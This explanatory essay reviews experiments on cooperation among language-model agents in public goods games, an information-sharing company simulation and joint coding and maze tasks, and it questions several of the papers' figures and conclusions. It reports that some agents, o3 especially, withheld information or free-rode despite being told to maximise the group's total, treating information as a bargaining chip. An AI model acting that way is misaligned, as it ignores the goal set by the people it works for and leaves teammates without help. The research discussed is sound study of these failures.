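Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but they could afford only one run each for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort. Agents in a run react to one another, so a run with seven agents over 15 rounds is only one example of how a group develops. The two models run once are also the only two in the unstable category. Averaging over five runs would have smoothed out similar swings in other models, so the "unstable" label may partly reflect the lack of repeats.

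The payoffs also do not divide neatly between ordinary and reasoning models. GPT-4o-mini contributed over 5 tokens more than o1-preview but earned less, because its agents punished each other more. GPT-4o earned the most, with the lowest contributions of any ordinary model and almost no punishment.

All the reasoning models come from OpenAI, while the ordinary ones come from three developers. The closest pairs are GPT-4o and o1-preview, which contributed 13.7 and 9.2 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, which contributed 14.9 and 5.4. Both differences are in the same direction as the one Li and Shirado found between GPT-4o and o1. They are good evidence that OpenAI's first reasoning models contributed less than its ordinary ones, but changes in training other than reasoning could also explain this.

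The prompts may also have influenced the results. An agent's record of past rounds includes its rank among the players, which could encourage it to compete with the others. The prompt for choosing a group includes the instruction to "reason deeply" for every model, so the ordinary models were also reasoning to some extent. The length of the visible history may have mattered too, as it did in Liu and colleagues' games.

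On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that developers may need training methods that explicitly foster pro-social reasoning. The o3-mini results don't rule this out, but they indicate more specifically that those agents needed to learn when punishment was worth its cost, as well as to contribute more.

Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the gap between ordinary and reasoning models may have narrowed since then, as it did in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games.

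### How much the sanctions mattered

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not run a version without sanctions, so we can't tell how much the sanctions raised any model's contributions. Llama's agents gave about 17 rewards for every punishment and still contributed nearly everything. In Gürerk's follow-up, a group of people who could only reward one another failed to sustain high contributions. Llama's cooperation therefore probably rested on something other than deterrence.

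DeepSeek-V3's results are harder to interpret. It contributed in only 23 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's one-shot game but gave 14.3 of 20 tokens here, even though contributing cost more. Sanctions could explain the difference, but so could the repeated rounds or the option to give part of the endowment.

In robustness checks, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed one setting at a time for Llama and o1-mini and ran each variation once. The table shows average contributions as a share of the endowment.

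| Setting | Llama-3.3-70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 93.5% | 26.9% |
| Multiplier of 1.2 | 93.7% | 19.8% |
| Multiplier of 2.5 | 94.0% | 7.1% |
| Punishment removes 1 token, not 3 | 94.0% | 30.7% |
| Punishing costs 3 tokens, not 1 | 92.3% | 16.7% |
| Endowment of 10 tokens | 94.7% | 49.6% |
| Endowment of 40 tokens | 85.8% | 15.1% |

Llama contributed just as much when punishment was weak or expensive, which suggests that it wasn't responding to the threat. It also contributed much more than o1-mini in every setting. But o1-mini's contribution rate ranged from 7% to 50%, so the checks confirm that Llama contributes more but provide little information about how much o1-mini contributes.

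Oddly, o1-mini contributed less at a multiplier of 2.5 than in the original game, free-riding in 90.5% of decisions, even though a contributor loses less and the group gains more. In a group of seven, a contributor gets back 0.36 of each token at that multiplier, compared with 0.23 in the original game. Self-interest alone doesn't explain the drop, because a selfish player would contribute nothing in a single round at either multiplier, and in a group of one or two would gain by contributing at 2.5.

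Contributions also fell when the multiplier dropped to 1.2, so some of the change in both directions may be chance. Groups of o1-mini agents can develop in very different ways, and a single run can't average out those differences.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote the instructions as a story about a community project, in which members "invest" and choose between an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group. Llama's contributions stayed at 94%. o1-mini contributed somewhat more, and its free-riding fell by about a third, from 69.3% to 45.7% of decisions. The researchers conclude that the wording did not significantly alter the models' core behaviour, which is true of the gap between the two models but not of how often o1-mini free-rode.

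The story version mentions the second 20 tokens only for members of the Accountable group, so joining would have looked more profitable than it was, at least until agents saw the results of earlier rounds. Yet o1-mini's agents still joined 28.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as before. Llama and o1-mini are the two extremes in the original results. None of these checks covers o3-mini, whose results fit the main claim least well.

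### When punishment lowers contributions

A later benchmark did compare games with and without punishment. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open models in several classic experiments against published human data. In the public goods game, four copies of a model played ten rounds. Each copy received 20 points per round, and the marginal return was 0.4. In one version, a copy could also spend one point to remove three from another.

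The option to punish raised contributions in the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison. It significantly lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment (rank correlation −0.84). Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions did not change.

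Bin Tareaf takes this to mean that groups of models respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. The difference may be partly because some models had little room to contribute more. Without punishment, four of the eleven models with complete data already gave at least 97% of their endowment in the last round. The correlation also doesn't show which change came first, because agents may punish more when they see contributions falling. With o3-mini, however, more punishment was correlated with higher contributions.

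### Contributions that rise over time

In Bin Tareaf's public goods game without punishment, eight of eleven models began by contributing within 10 percentage points of the human average of 50%, but none ended close to the human figure of 15%. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell in one. Gemma 2 9B's rose from 50% to 99%. A simple program designed to act like a conditional cooperator reduced its contributions from 48% to 7%, much as people do.

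Contributions fell only for Qwen3-32B, from 15% to nothing. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models contributed less by the last round, from everything at 4 and 8 billion parameters to half at 14 billion and nothing at 32 billion. But in the Qwen2.5 family, contributions rose with size, from 48% at 7 billion parameters to 79% at 14 billion. If size is a rough guide to capability, these results show no consistent relationship between capability and contributions.

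These public goods results don't test reasoning. Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, and the only reasoning model in the set, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, completed one standard run of this game.

The benchmark's repeated prisoner's dilemma is more informative. When Bin Tareaf asked Qwen3-8B to think step by step, its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points. Li and Shirado saw a similar but smaller drop in GPT-4o, also without changing the model itself. Qwen2.5-14B's cooperation rate, however, varied by only 9 points across all the changes to its instructions and settings, including the request to think step by step.

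Bin Tareaf also found that swapping the order of the two actions cut cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. Option order may therefore have inflated some of Li and Shirado's cooperation rates.

### Adding agents that always contribute

Some models do show a human-like decline. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten agents played ten rounds with a marginal return of 0.3. Earnings carried over, so in each round an agent decided what share of its accumulated wealth to contribute. A group that contributed everything would triple its wealth every round.

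Contributions typically started at about 55% of wealth and then fell, by around 3 percentage points a round in the baseline. GPT-4.1 started highest and had the steepest decline, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most likely to increase its contributions as the game went on. DeepSeek-V3's contributions fell in the baseline, which had no sanctions, but had risen in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, where sanctions were available. Sanctions could explain the difference, though the games differ in many other ways.

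Hu and colleagues then replaced one or two agents in each group with programs that contributed everything in every round. One such program stopped the decline almost completely, and with two, contributions rose by about 1 percentage point a round. Letting agents see each individual's contribution, not just the group average, helped about as much as adding one program.

To test whether the agents had adopted a lasting norm, Hu and colleagues moved them to a single round with nine strangers. Agents that had played alongside the committed contributors generally gave no more than those that had not. GPT-4.1 gave very little, except after games in which there were two committed contributors and contributions were public.

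Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents complied with their surroundings without adopting cooperation as a value. The test can't fully support that conclusion, because a single round with strangers offers no reason to build goodwill. An agent with the same aims in both games could sensibly contribute in the repeated game and keep its wealth in the single round.

Hu and colleagues' claim that the other agents took advantage of the committed contributors is also weak. They asked each agent to predict the others' average contribution and compared this with what the agent gave. With two committed contributors in the group, agents gave less relative to their predictions. But those two give everything, which raises the average by itself. If everyone else gives 50%, an agent's nine partners give about 61% on average. An agent that predicts this correctly and still gives 50% looks less generous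 than it would without the committed contributors, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

All the models in this experiment wrote out their reasoning before deciding, so the experiment doesn't compare them with agents that didn't reason. The results concern how agents influence one another, and they suggest that a model's average contribution in self-play depends heavily on the other agents in the group, since one reliable contributor among ten agents was enough to hold contributions roughly steady.

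### When the group must wait for a return

In the games described so far, a contribution returns something in the same round. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* introduces a version in which a group must invest for a while before receiving anything, as with a bridge that is useless until finished. Agents running Qwen2.5-7B drifted towards free-riding and their groups stalled, while agents running Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage.

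The paper presents Qwen as the model with stronger reasoning and attributes its failure to excessive rationality. But Qwen and the model it is compared with are both ordinary models, and they come from different developers, so the result could be explained by many other differences between them. Free-riding also isn't always the rational choice in such a game. If one more contribution would finish the project, even a selfish player can gain by contributing. The problem is partly coordination, because each agent needs some assurance that the others will keep investing.

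The communication results fit this explanation. When agents could exchange messages, specific numerical commitments made cooperation substantially higher and more stable, while vague slogans helped only a little. An agent can compare a promised number with what its partner contributes. External incentives were sometimes ineffective in the early phase, when resources were scarce, but groups that mixed different kinds of agents were more likely to escape the deadlock.

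## An experiment in which helping costs nothing

In the earlier games, a model that kept its tokens may simply have been playing well. Yadav and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their experiment by making help free. Some of their teams still completed less than a fifth of the tasks a fully cooperative team would have.

### From a request to a finished task

Ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds in the fictional company. There are 100 pieces of information, with names such as "Q4 sales data", and each agent starts with ten of them. Each agent always has two open tasks. A task requires four pieces, which software picks at random from the 100, so at the start an agent lacks 3.6 of the four on average. Submitting a finished task earns $10,000, and a new task replaces it.

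The agents move once per round, in random order. On its turn, an agent gets a prompt that lists its tasks and pieces, its messages and past actions, every agent's revenue, and a public directory of who holds which piece. It replies with a list of actions.

Suppose agent 4 needs the Region 5 market data. In round 1, it finds in the directory that agent 2 has this piece and messages agent 2 to ask for it. If agent 2 moves later in the same round, it sees the message and can send the piece straight away. To do so, it must type the exact name of the piece and its value, a whole number. Both agents then hold the piece. In round 2, agent 4 submits the task if the other pieces have also arrived. It sees its replacement task only on its next turn, in round 3, when it starts asking again.

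Agent 2 could also have sent a false value. A task completed with a false value earns half as much, and the agent that submits it bears the whole loss.

Each task therefore takes at least two rounds, unless the agent already holds everything it needs. With N agents, L open tasks per agent and T rounds, the most a team can normally complete is

$$N \times L \times \lfloor T/2 \rfloor = 10 \times 2 \times 10 = 200$$

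Yadav and colleagues checked this with a scripted team that always asks every holder, always shares and always submits at once. It completed 204 tasks on average. The team completes the extra four because pieces spread as agents share them, so agents need to ask for less as the run goes on. They use this average as the perfect-play ceiling against which they measure the language models.

This ceiling is probably too high for a team that has to wait for replies. If agent 2 has already moved when agent 4 asks, it can't reply until round 2, and it may then move after agent 4. Each of these events has a probability of one half, so one reply in four comes too late for the requester's next turn. An agent that needs pieces from three teammates gets them all by its next turn only about half the time, and otherwise waits another round. The average task would then take 2.5 rounds, and a flawless team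 would complete about 160 tasks.

The scripted team seems to avoid these delays, presumably because software fulfils its requests immediately. In a shorter, ten-round version, it completed 100 tasks, the number a fixed two-round cycle gives.

### How the eight models did

Yadav and colleagues ran each model five times. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Response rate | Pipeline efficiency | Messages per task |
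|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 3.5 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% | 5.0 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% | 29.0 |
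| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% | 24.0 |
| Scripted team | 204.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.7 |

The response rate is the percentage of requests that receive a truthful reply. It can exceed 100% because agents sometimes send pieces that nobody asked for. Pipeline efficiency is the share of ready tasks that agents submit, where a task is ready once its agent holds all four pieces.

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 tasks, about as many as a flawless team could if it had to wait for replies. In runs where agents handled both the requests and the replies, no model completed more than 166, even when the prompt spelled out the ideal policy. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's 21% shortfall is probably weak evidence of unwillingness to help.

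Agents running o3 exchanged about 1,000 messages per run, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents, but completed about a fifth as many tasks. They still answered 60% of requests.

Models failed in different ways. GPT-5-mini's agents submitted nearly every task that was ready but answered fewer than half of the requests they received. GPT-4.1-mini's agents answered 77% of requests but completed almost no tasks.

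The task totals are a safer measure than the response rates, however. In an appendix, Yadav and colleagues give different response rates (70.5% for o3-mini and 15.8% for GPT-4.1-mini) for what appear to be the same runs, with the same task totals and margins of error. The two tables must count replies differently.

These results don't show a simple relationship between reasoning and cooperation. GPT-4.1-mini, the only one of the eight models without a reasoning mode, came last, and a reasoning model came first. All eight models date from 2025, so the experiment can't show whether today's much stronger models would have the same trouble.

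### What eight models can show about capability

Yadav and colleagues measured capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ratings had almost no correlation with the number of tasks completed (r = 0.16, p = 0.71), and the correlation based on the models' ranks was 0.08.

With only eight models, this is weak evidence that capability makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong tendency for capable models to do either worse or better. A correlation needed to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The models also aren't fully independent data points. Four come from OpenAI and completed 57 tasks on average, compared with 112 for the other four, so the developer may matter as much as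 the rating.

The paper's title raises the question of whether more capable models are less cooperative, and the main evidence that they are comes from OpenAI's two models. The stronger one, o3, completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini, a gap far larger than the margins of error. Google's models showed the opposite pattern, with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro completing more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results do show that a high rating doesn't guarantee good teamwork.

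Task totals also mix competence with cooperation, and capability could affect the two in different directions.

Capability did matter in a related experiment. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two copies of a model half the information for puzzles that one copy could usually solve with all of it. They measured how much worse the pair did than the single copy. Across eleven models, this loss shrank steadily as capability rose, and the weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success.

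The pairs in that experiment worked towards one answer and one score, so neither agent had earnings of its own to protect. Sun and colleagues also didn't test o3, the model that most weakens the link between capability and cooperation in Yadav and colleagues' data. GPT-4.1-mini is the only model in both experiments. Capable models may be better at combining information with a partner, but some of them behave differently when each agent earns its own revenue.

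### Automating one side of the exchange

To find out why teams fell short, Yadav and colleagues ran the experiment again with software handling one side of each exchange.

With automatic replies, software immediately and truthfully answers every request. The agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks, so Yadav and colleagues treat the result as a measure of competence. With automatic requests, software asks the listed holders for every missing piece in every round. The agents decide whether to send the pieces, and the result is meant to measure cooperation. The table shows each result as a share of the ceiling.

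| Model | Neither automatic | Automatic replies | Automatic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 25.6% | 86.4% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

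o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored low in the original version, but for different reasons. When software answered the requests, o3's score rose to 94.9%, so its agents clearly knew how to ask for information and submit tasks. When software made the requests instead, o3 stayed at 15.2%. Automatic replies didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it reached 86.4% when software made the requests. Its agents shared well enough but were poor at asking.

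Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared nearly everything when software made the requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 161 tasks to 202, which also fits the earlier point about delays. If the software makes its requests before any agent moves, every agent can reply in the same round, so none has to wait for a late reply.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly because their agents choose not to share, and they trace this to the instruction-utility gap. But all eight models faced the same gap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 mostly shared despite it. So the gap describes a situation where models can fail to help, but it doesn't explain why only some of them do.

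### Whether the models withheld on purpose

In a summary for general readers on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, Yadav and colleagues write that many models "refused" to help. "Refused" is a strong word for agents that answered between 45% and 95% of requests in the original version.

The evidence that agents withheld information deliberately is strongest for o3. Its agents had no trouble with the other parts of the job, and many of their written thoughts describe information as something to bargain with. A small payment for each shared piece nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed. A lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for that increase, because paying an agent doesn't make it better at reading its messages.

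But even with the two automated versions, nobody measured skill at sending separately from willingness to send. When replies are automatic, an agent never has to send a piece, so a high score doesn't prove that it can do so correctly. Sending is the most demanding action in the prompt, because the agent has to match each request to the right recipient, the exact name and the right value. An agent that gets any of these wrong looks the same in the task totals as one that withholds.

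#### o3-mini does worse when software asks

The result for o3-mini is the hardest to explain by simple unwillingness to share. Its team completed 103 tasks when agents made their own requests and only 35 when software made them. If the agents had a fixed reluctance to share, the software's more thorough requests should have elicited more information, or at worst made no difference.

Its response rate didn't clearly fall either. It was 76.5% with automatic requests, compared with 94.6% or 70.5% before, depending on the table. GPT-5-mini's agents answered a larger share of requests under the automatic system (65.0%, up from 45.4%), but the team completed half as many tasks.

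The size of the drop is also puzzling. Software repeats the request for a missing piece in every round. If o3-mini's agents had overlooked a quarter of these requests at random, most pieces would have arrived within two rounds and the team would have completed well over 100 tasks. So either the agents repeatedly failed to send the same pieces, or many of the replies counted in the response rate didn't help the recipient.

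Message overload could produce this pattern. At the start, the ten agents together lack about 72 pieces, so each receives around seven requests per round. If an agent leaves some unanswered, they come back in the next round on top of any new ones. The agent might lose track of what it has already sent and keep overlooking the same items.

*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies (2026)* shows how badly an agent can do when it loses track of parallel conversations. An agent with limited memory had to arrange up to 20 meetings at once. When it had 20 to arrange and dropped its oldest messages to save space, 97% of its proposals repeated a time that someone had already rejected. That agent failed because messages were missing, whereas Yadav and colleagues' agents may have had their whole history in view.

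A long history could also make a model less willing to help. Liu and colleagues found that some models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds (see the second section). In their prisoner's dilemma without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 99% with one visible round to 25% with 80, while the other six models stayed above 93% at every length. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff in that game, so the result may not apply here, but it shows that a long history can affect one model and have little effect on others.

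Overload can't be a general explanation, because five of the eight models did better with automatic requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is far from the strongest of them, nearly tripled its output. If overload is the cause, it must affect OpenAI's reasoning models more than the others. A version of the experiment in which software repeats only some of the requests, or shows the agent a short list of unanswered ones, would test this directly.

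#### Tasks that were ready but not submitted

Withholding also can't explain why o3's agents were slow to submit finished tasks. An agent that doesn't submit a finished task loses $10,000 for itself and for the group, so neither selfishness nor rivalry gives it a reason to wait.

o3's pipeline efficiency of 44.6% seems to mean that its agents never submitted more than half of their ready tasks. That can't be quite right. An agent gets a new task only after submitting one, so a team that submitted 34 tasks and had 20 still open had 54 in total. Even if every one of those had been ready, the team would have submitted 63% of them. The software probably counts a ready task again for every round that it waits.

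On that assumption, o3's finished tasks went unsubmitted for a total of about 43 extra rounds. The team had 20 open tasks in each of 20 rounds, or 400 task-rounds, so late submission used only about a tenth of its capacity. Most of the time, o3's tasks were still missing information, which is consistent with Yadav and colleagues' focus on sharing but doesn't explain why the information didn't arrive.

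With automatic replies, all the pieces of a task came at once, and o3 submitted every ready task, so its agents evidently knew how to submit. In the original version, the pieces arrive over several rounds, among many messages, which makes it easier to miss that a task is complete.

An example prompt in the appendix suggests another possible cause. Its notifications show that the agent has received the Department 3 budget, the last piece its second task needs, but the agent's information list omits that piece. The instructions tell agents to submit only when every piece is on the list, so an agent that followed them would not submit a task that was ready. Yadav and colleagues may have written the example by hand, in which case the mismatch doesn't help explain the agents' behavior. If the software produced it, some of the agents' apparent mistakes were faults in the experiment.

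#### Waiting for the other agent to go first

Besides refusal and confusion, another possibility is that o3 is willing to share, but only after another agent has shared with it. Some of its written thoughts describe a plan to wait for replies before sending anything. This might do little harm in a mixed team, where a more generous agent would go first, but in self-play ten agents with the same plan wait for one another.

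A standoff like this would explain why o3 scores about 15% whether or not software makes the requests, and why it does so well when software replies. It would count as a failure of cooperation, since the instruction gives no reason to wait, but a milder one than refusing to help. One generous teammate might be enough to fix it, much as one committed contributor steadied Hu and colleagues' groups of ten. Yadav and colleagues only ran teams of identical agents, so they couldn't observe the effect of a more generous teammate.

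o3's agents may also have misunderstood what sending does. One wrote that it would wait so that it could "retain what I need", as if sending a piece meant losing it. The prompt tells agents to use the send action to "transfer" information, which could give that impression. The directory does show that senders keep their copies, but an agent has to notice this.

#### A prompt that looks like a contest

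In the paper's example of the revenue board, the ten agents have earned between $30,000 and $120,000, and "YOU" marks the agent reading it. The instruction is to achieve the highest total, but the board looks like a league table and doesn't show a total.

The prompt also tells agents that they can change a value before sending it, and that this cuts the revenue from the recipient's task. An agent trying to work out what kind of game it is in might take these details as signs of a competition.

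If so, o3's agents misunderstood the goal. The instruction was clear enough that they still failed to follow it, but misunderstanding the goal is different from being indifferent to the group, and a change to the prompt might fix it. The board can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents saw the same board and shared freely. When Yadav and colleagues hid the board and some other information, o3 improved only from 34 tasks to 42.

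Little evidence suggests that o3's agents got ahead of one another by holding back. Yadav and colleagues measured inequality within each team with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent completes the same number of tasks and close to 1 when one agent completes nearly all of them. For o3 it was 0.21. With only 34 tasks among ten agents, chance alone could produce that much inequality.

### Longer runs and larger teams

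Yadav and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 and 30 rounds, and with 20 agents over the usual 20 rounds. The scripted team completed 100 tasks in 10 rounds, 314 in 30 rounds and 400 with 20 agents. The table shows each model's total as a share of the ceiling for that setup.

| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 79% | 83% | 73% |
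| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 65% | 61% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 41% | 68% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 37% | 39% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 30% | 25% | 27% |
| o3 | 15% | 17% | 25% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 6% | 4% | 7% |

o3-mini beat o3 in every column, so that comparison doesn't depend on the length of the run or the size of the team.

o3 did better in longer runs. It completed 34 tasks in 20 rounds and 80 in 30, although the 30-round average has a wide margin of error of 25 tasks either way. This counts against overload as the explanation for o3, because its message history would have been longest in those runs. Perhaps its agents gradually got past their standoff, or needed less help as pieces spread through the team.

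GPT-4.1-mini shows the opposite pattern. It completed 10 tasks in 10 rounds, 12 in 20 and 11 in 30, so its agents seem to have stopped completing tasks after the first ten rounds. For this model, a growing history could well be the reason.

Yadav and colleagues' pipeline efficiencies for ten and 20 agents are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The paper reports that efficiency dropped sharply for nearly every model with 20 agents, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and treats this as evidence that larger teams have serious trouble coordinating. However, the 20-agent figures are the number of tasks completed divided by 400. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten-agent team scored about 80%, so the real decline is modest.

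The same problem affects o3, whose efficiency supposedly fell by more than half, from 44.6% to 18.4%. Its output more than doubled, from 34 tasks to 73, as one would expect if there were twice as many agents and each worked as well as before. Only Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 lost more than ten percentage points relative to the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1's 20 agents completed no more tasks in total than its usual ten agents did.

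DeepSeek-R1's results are erratic. Its team completed 76 tasks in 10 rounds, 84 in 20 and 215 in 30, and there is no obvious reason for such uneven increases. The margin of error for the 20-round runs is ±31 tasks, so some of those teams probably did much worse than others. Five runs per model are too few to average out that variation.

The 20-round totals also differ between parts of the paper. For DeepSeek-R1, the main results give 93.5 tasks, the comparison of run lengths gives 84.4, and the analysis of agents' written thoughts gives 156.4. For GPT-5-mini, the corresponding figures are 78.7, 75.2 and 113.6. For o3-mini, the first two are both 102.8, but the third is 27.2. If 27.2 were correct, o3-mini would fall below o3's 34.4, and the paper would lose its main example of a weaker model beating a stronger one.

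The other run lengths help show which totals to trust. o3-mini completed 55 tasks in 10 rounds and 155 in 30, so 103 is a much more plausible total for 20 rounds than 27, and its lead over o3 probably holds. By the same reasoning, 156 is a more plausible total for DeepSeek-R1 than 84 or 94. That would put it close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its middling score in the main results may then reflect a few bad runs more than how its agents normally cooperate.

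## Other tasks in which the agents share a goal

In Yadav and colleagues' company, agents lost nothing by sharing, but each still had its own revenue. Other researchers have given agents a single result that they reach or miss together. Selfish and generous agents then have the same goal, so when such a team fails, the most likely reason is that its members can't coordinate well enough.

### Mazes with half the map hidden

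Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on small mazes. Each maze is a six-by-six grid with walls in about 30% of the cells, and the shortest route usually takes seven to nine steps. The researchers made two copies of each maze and hid about half the cells in each, so that together the copies show the whole maze. Two agents received one copy each and talked however they liked for up to 50 turns. They had to agree on every move. GPT-4.1 then extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and software checked it against the full maze.

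If the shortest route has *a* steps and the agents stop *b* steps from the goal, they score (*a* − *b*)/*a*. The score is 1 if they reach the goal and 0 if they make no progress.

To separate teamwork from skill at mazes, Davidson and colleagues also tested a single agent, first with the whole map and then with both half-maps. About half of the models solved the whole map almost every time. Combining two half-maps significantly hurt only about a third of them. But when two copies of a model held one half each, nearly every model did worse than it had alone. The rules may explain some of that loss, since a lone agent could plan and review a whole route, while a pair had to agree on one move at a time.

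Larger models and reasoning models tended to do better in pairs. Two copies of o3 scored 0.88, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.1 and 0.39 for GPT-4.1-mini. The largest drops were among distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Grok 3 mini is also small but reportedly not distilled, and its pairs scored 0.90.

Many pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one conversation, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner, another copy of the model, read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the agents didn't notice the mix-up at first.

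The score also depended on which agent spoke first. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 started and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3 opened by defining its coordinates and listing every cell, then asked about the ones it couldn't see. When GPT-4.1-mini opened with a vague proposal to move right, o3 adopted its partner's style and planned only a step or two ahead. The order made no difference when o3 worked with GPT-4.1.

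A pair of weak models improved substantially when o3 wrote the opening message and then left the conversation. o3 had seen only half the map, so it couldn't give away the route. However, a message listing every cell o3 could see would give the partner the whole map, so the weak models may have improved partly because they had less left to coordinate.

### Two coding agents, one program

Programmers who share a project face a similar problem, because each sees only part of what the others are doing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents each write one new feature. The features are compatible, but most require changes to overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's code. Software then merges their changes,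 and the pair succeeds only if the result passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent writes both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The models that programmed best also did best in pairs, so capability didn't make teamwork worse. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored over 20 percentage points lower in pairs than alone. Khatua and colleagues contrast this with human teams, which usually gain from extra members. They tested only models, though, and people who couldn't see each other's code might also do worse together.

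Newer models still have this problem. According to *Relic* (2026), a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks and a pair solved 13. With added software to organise their work, a pair solved 28.

Larger teams can do worse still. On 46 of the CooperBench tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four. In *CoCoBench* (2026), where teams plan physical tasks, the average fell only from 49% to 43%. Strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol stayed comparatively steady.

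*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) varied what each agent knew. Claude Opus 4.8 agents received 85 pairs of requests. Some pairs were contradictory: the obvious solutions would change the same code in incompatible ways, although one program could satisfy both requests. Others were complementary, so the two pieces of code had to fit together. The table shows how often the final program satisfied both requests.

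| Set-up | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents with a message channel | 20% | 63% |
| Message channel, and each sees the other's request | 56% | 83% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |

The agents in the second row didn't know they had a partner, so their failures can't be failures to cooperate. The fourth and fifth rows are more informative. Agents with a message channel could have sent each other their requests. When the researchers gave each agent its partner's request instead, success on contradictory tasks rose from 20% to 56%. But the agents given these requests were also told to solve both problems together, so part of the gain may come from agents doing both jobs themselves.

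### Why the pairs fail

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause. In 21 runs (42%), one agent had clearly described its work and the other acted as if that work didn't exist. In 16 (32%), an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the remaining 13 (26%), the agents never exchanged the information they needed, for example because a direct question went unanswered. These counts are small enough that the order of the causes could easily be due to chance.

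#### Not communicating what matters

The agents used up to 20% of their actions on messages. With a plain merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20%, because the agents avoided editing the same lines. But once software resolved the simple conflicts, GPT-5 succeeded 28% of the time with or without messages.

One pair of agents had to add two options to the same function. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. They never confirmed what one option's default should be, and their versions were inconsistent.

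#### Not modelling the partner

Mediratta and colleagues found a clear example in handovers from one agent to another. Agents that could see the history of earlier edits overwrote their partner's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% for agents that saw only the current code. The agents with the history often judged the earlier edits against their own request and replaced them as failed attempts at it, apparently without considering that the other agent might have had a different request.

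Agents can also make the opposite mistake and defer to each other too much. In a later GPT-5.5 run published on the CooperBench (2026) website, agents could copy each other's code as they worked. Some pairs ended up with two identical programs that contained only one of the features.

#### Not keeping to an agreement

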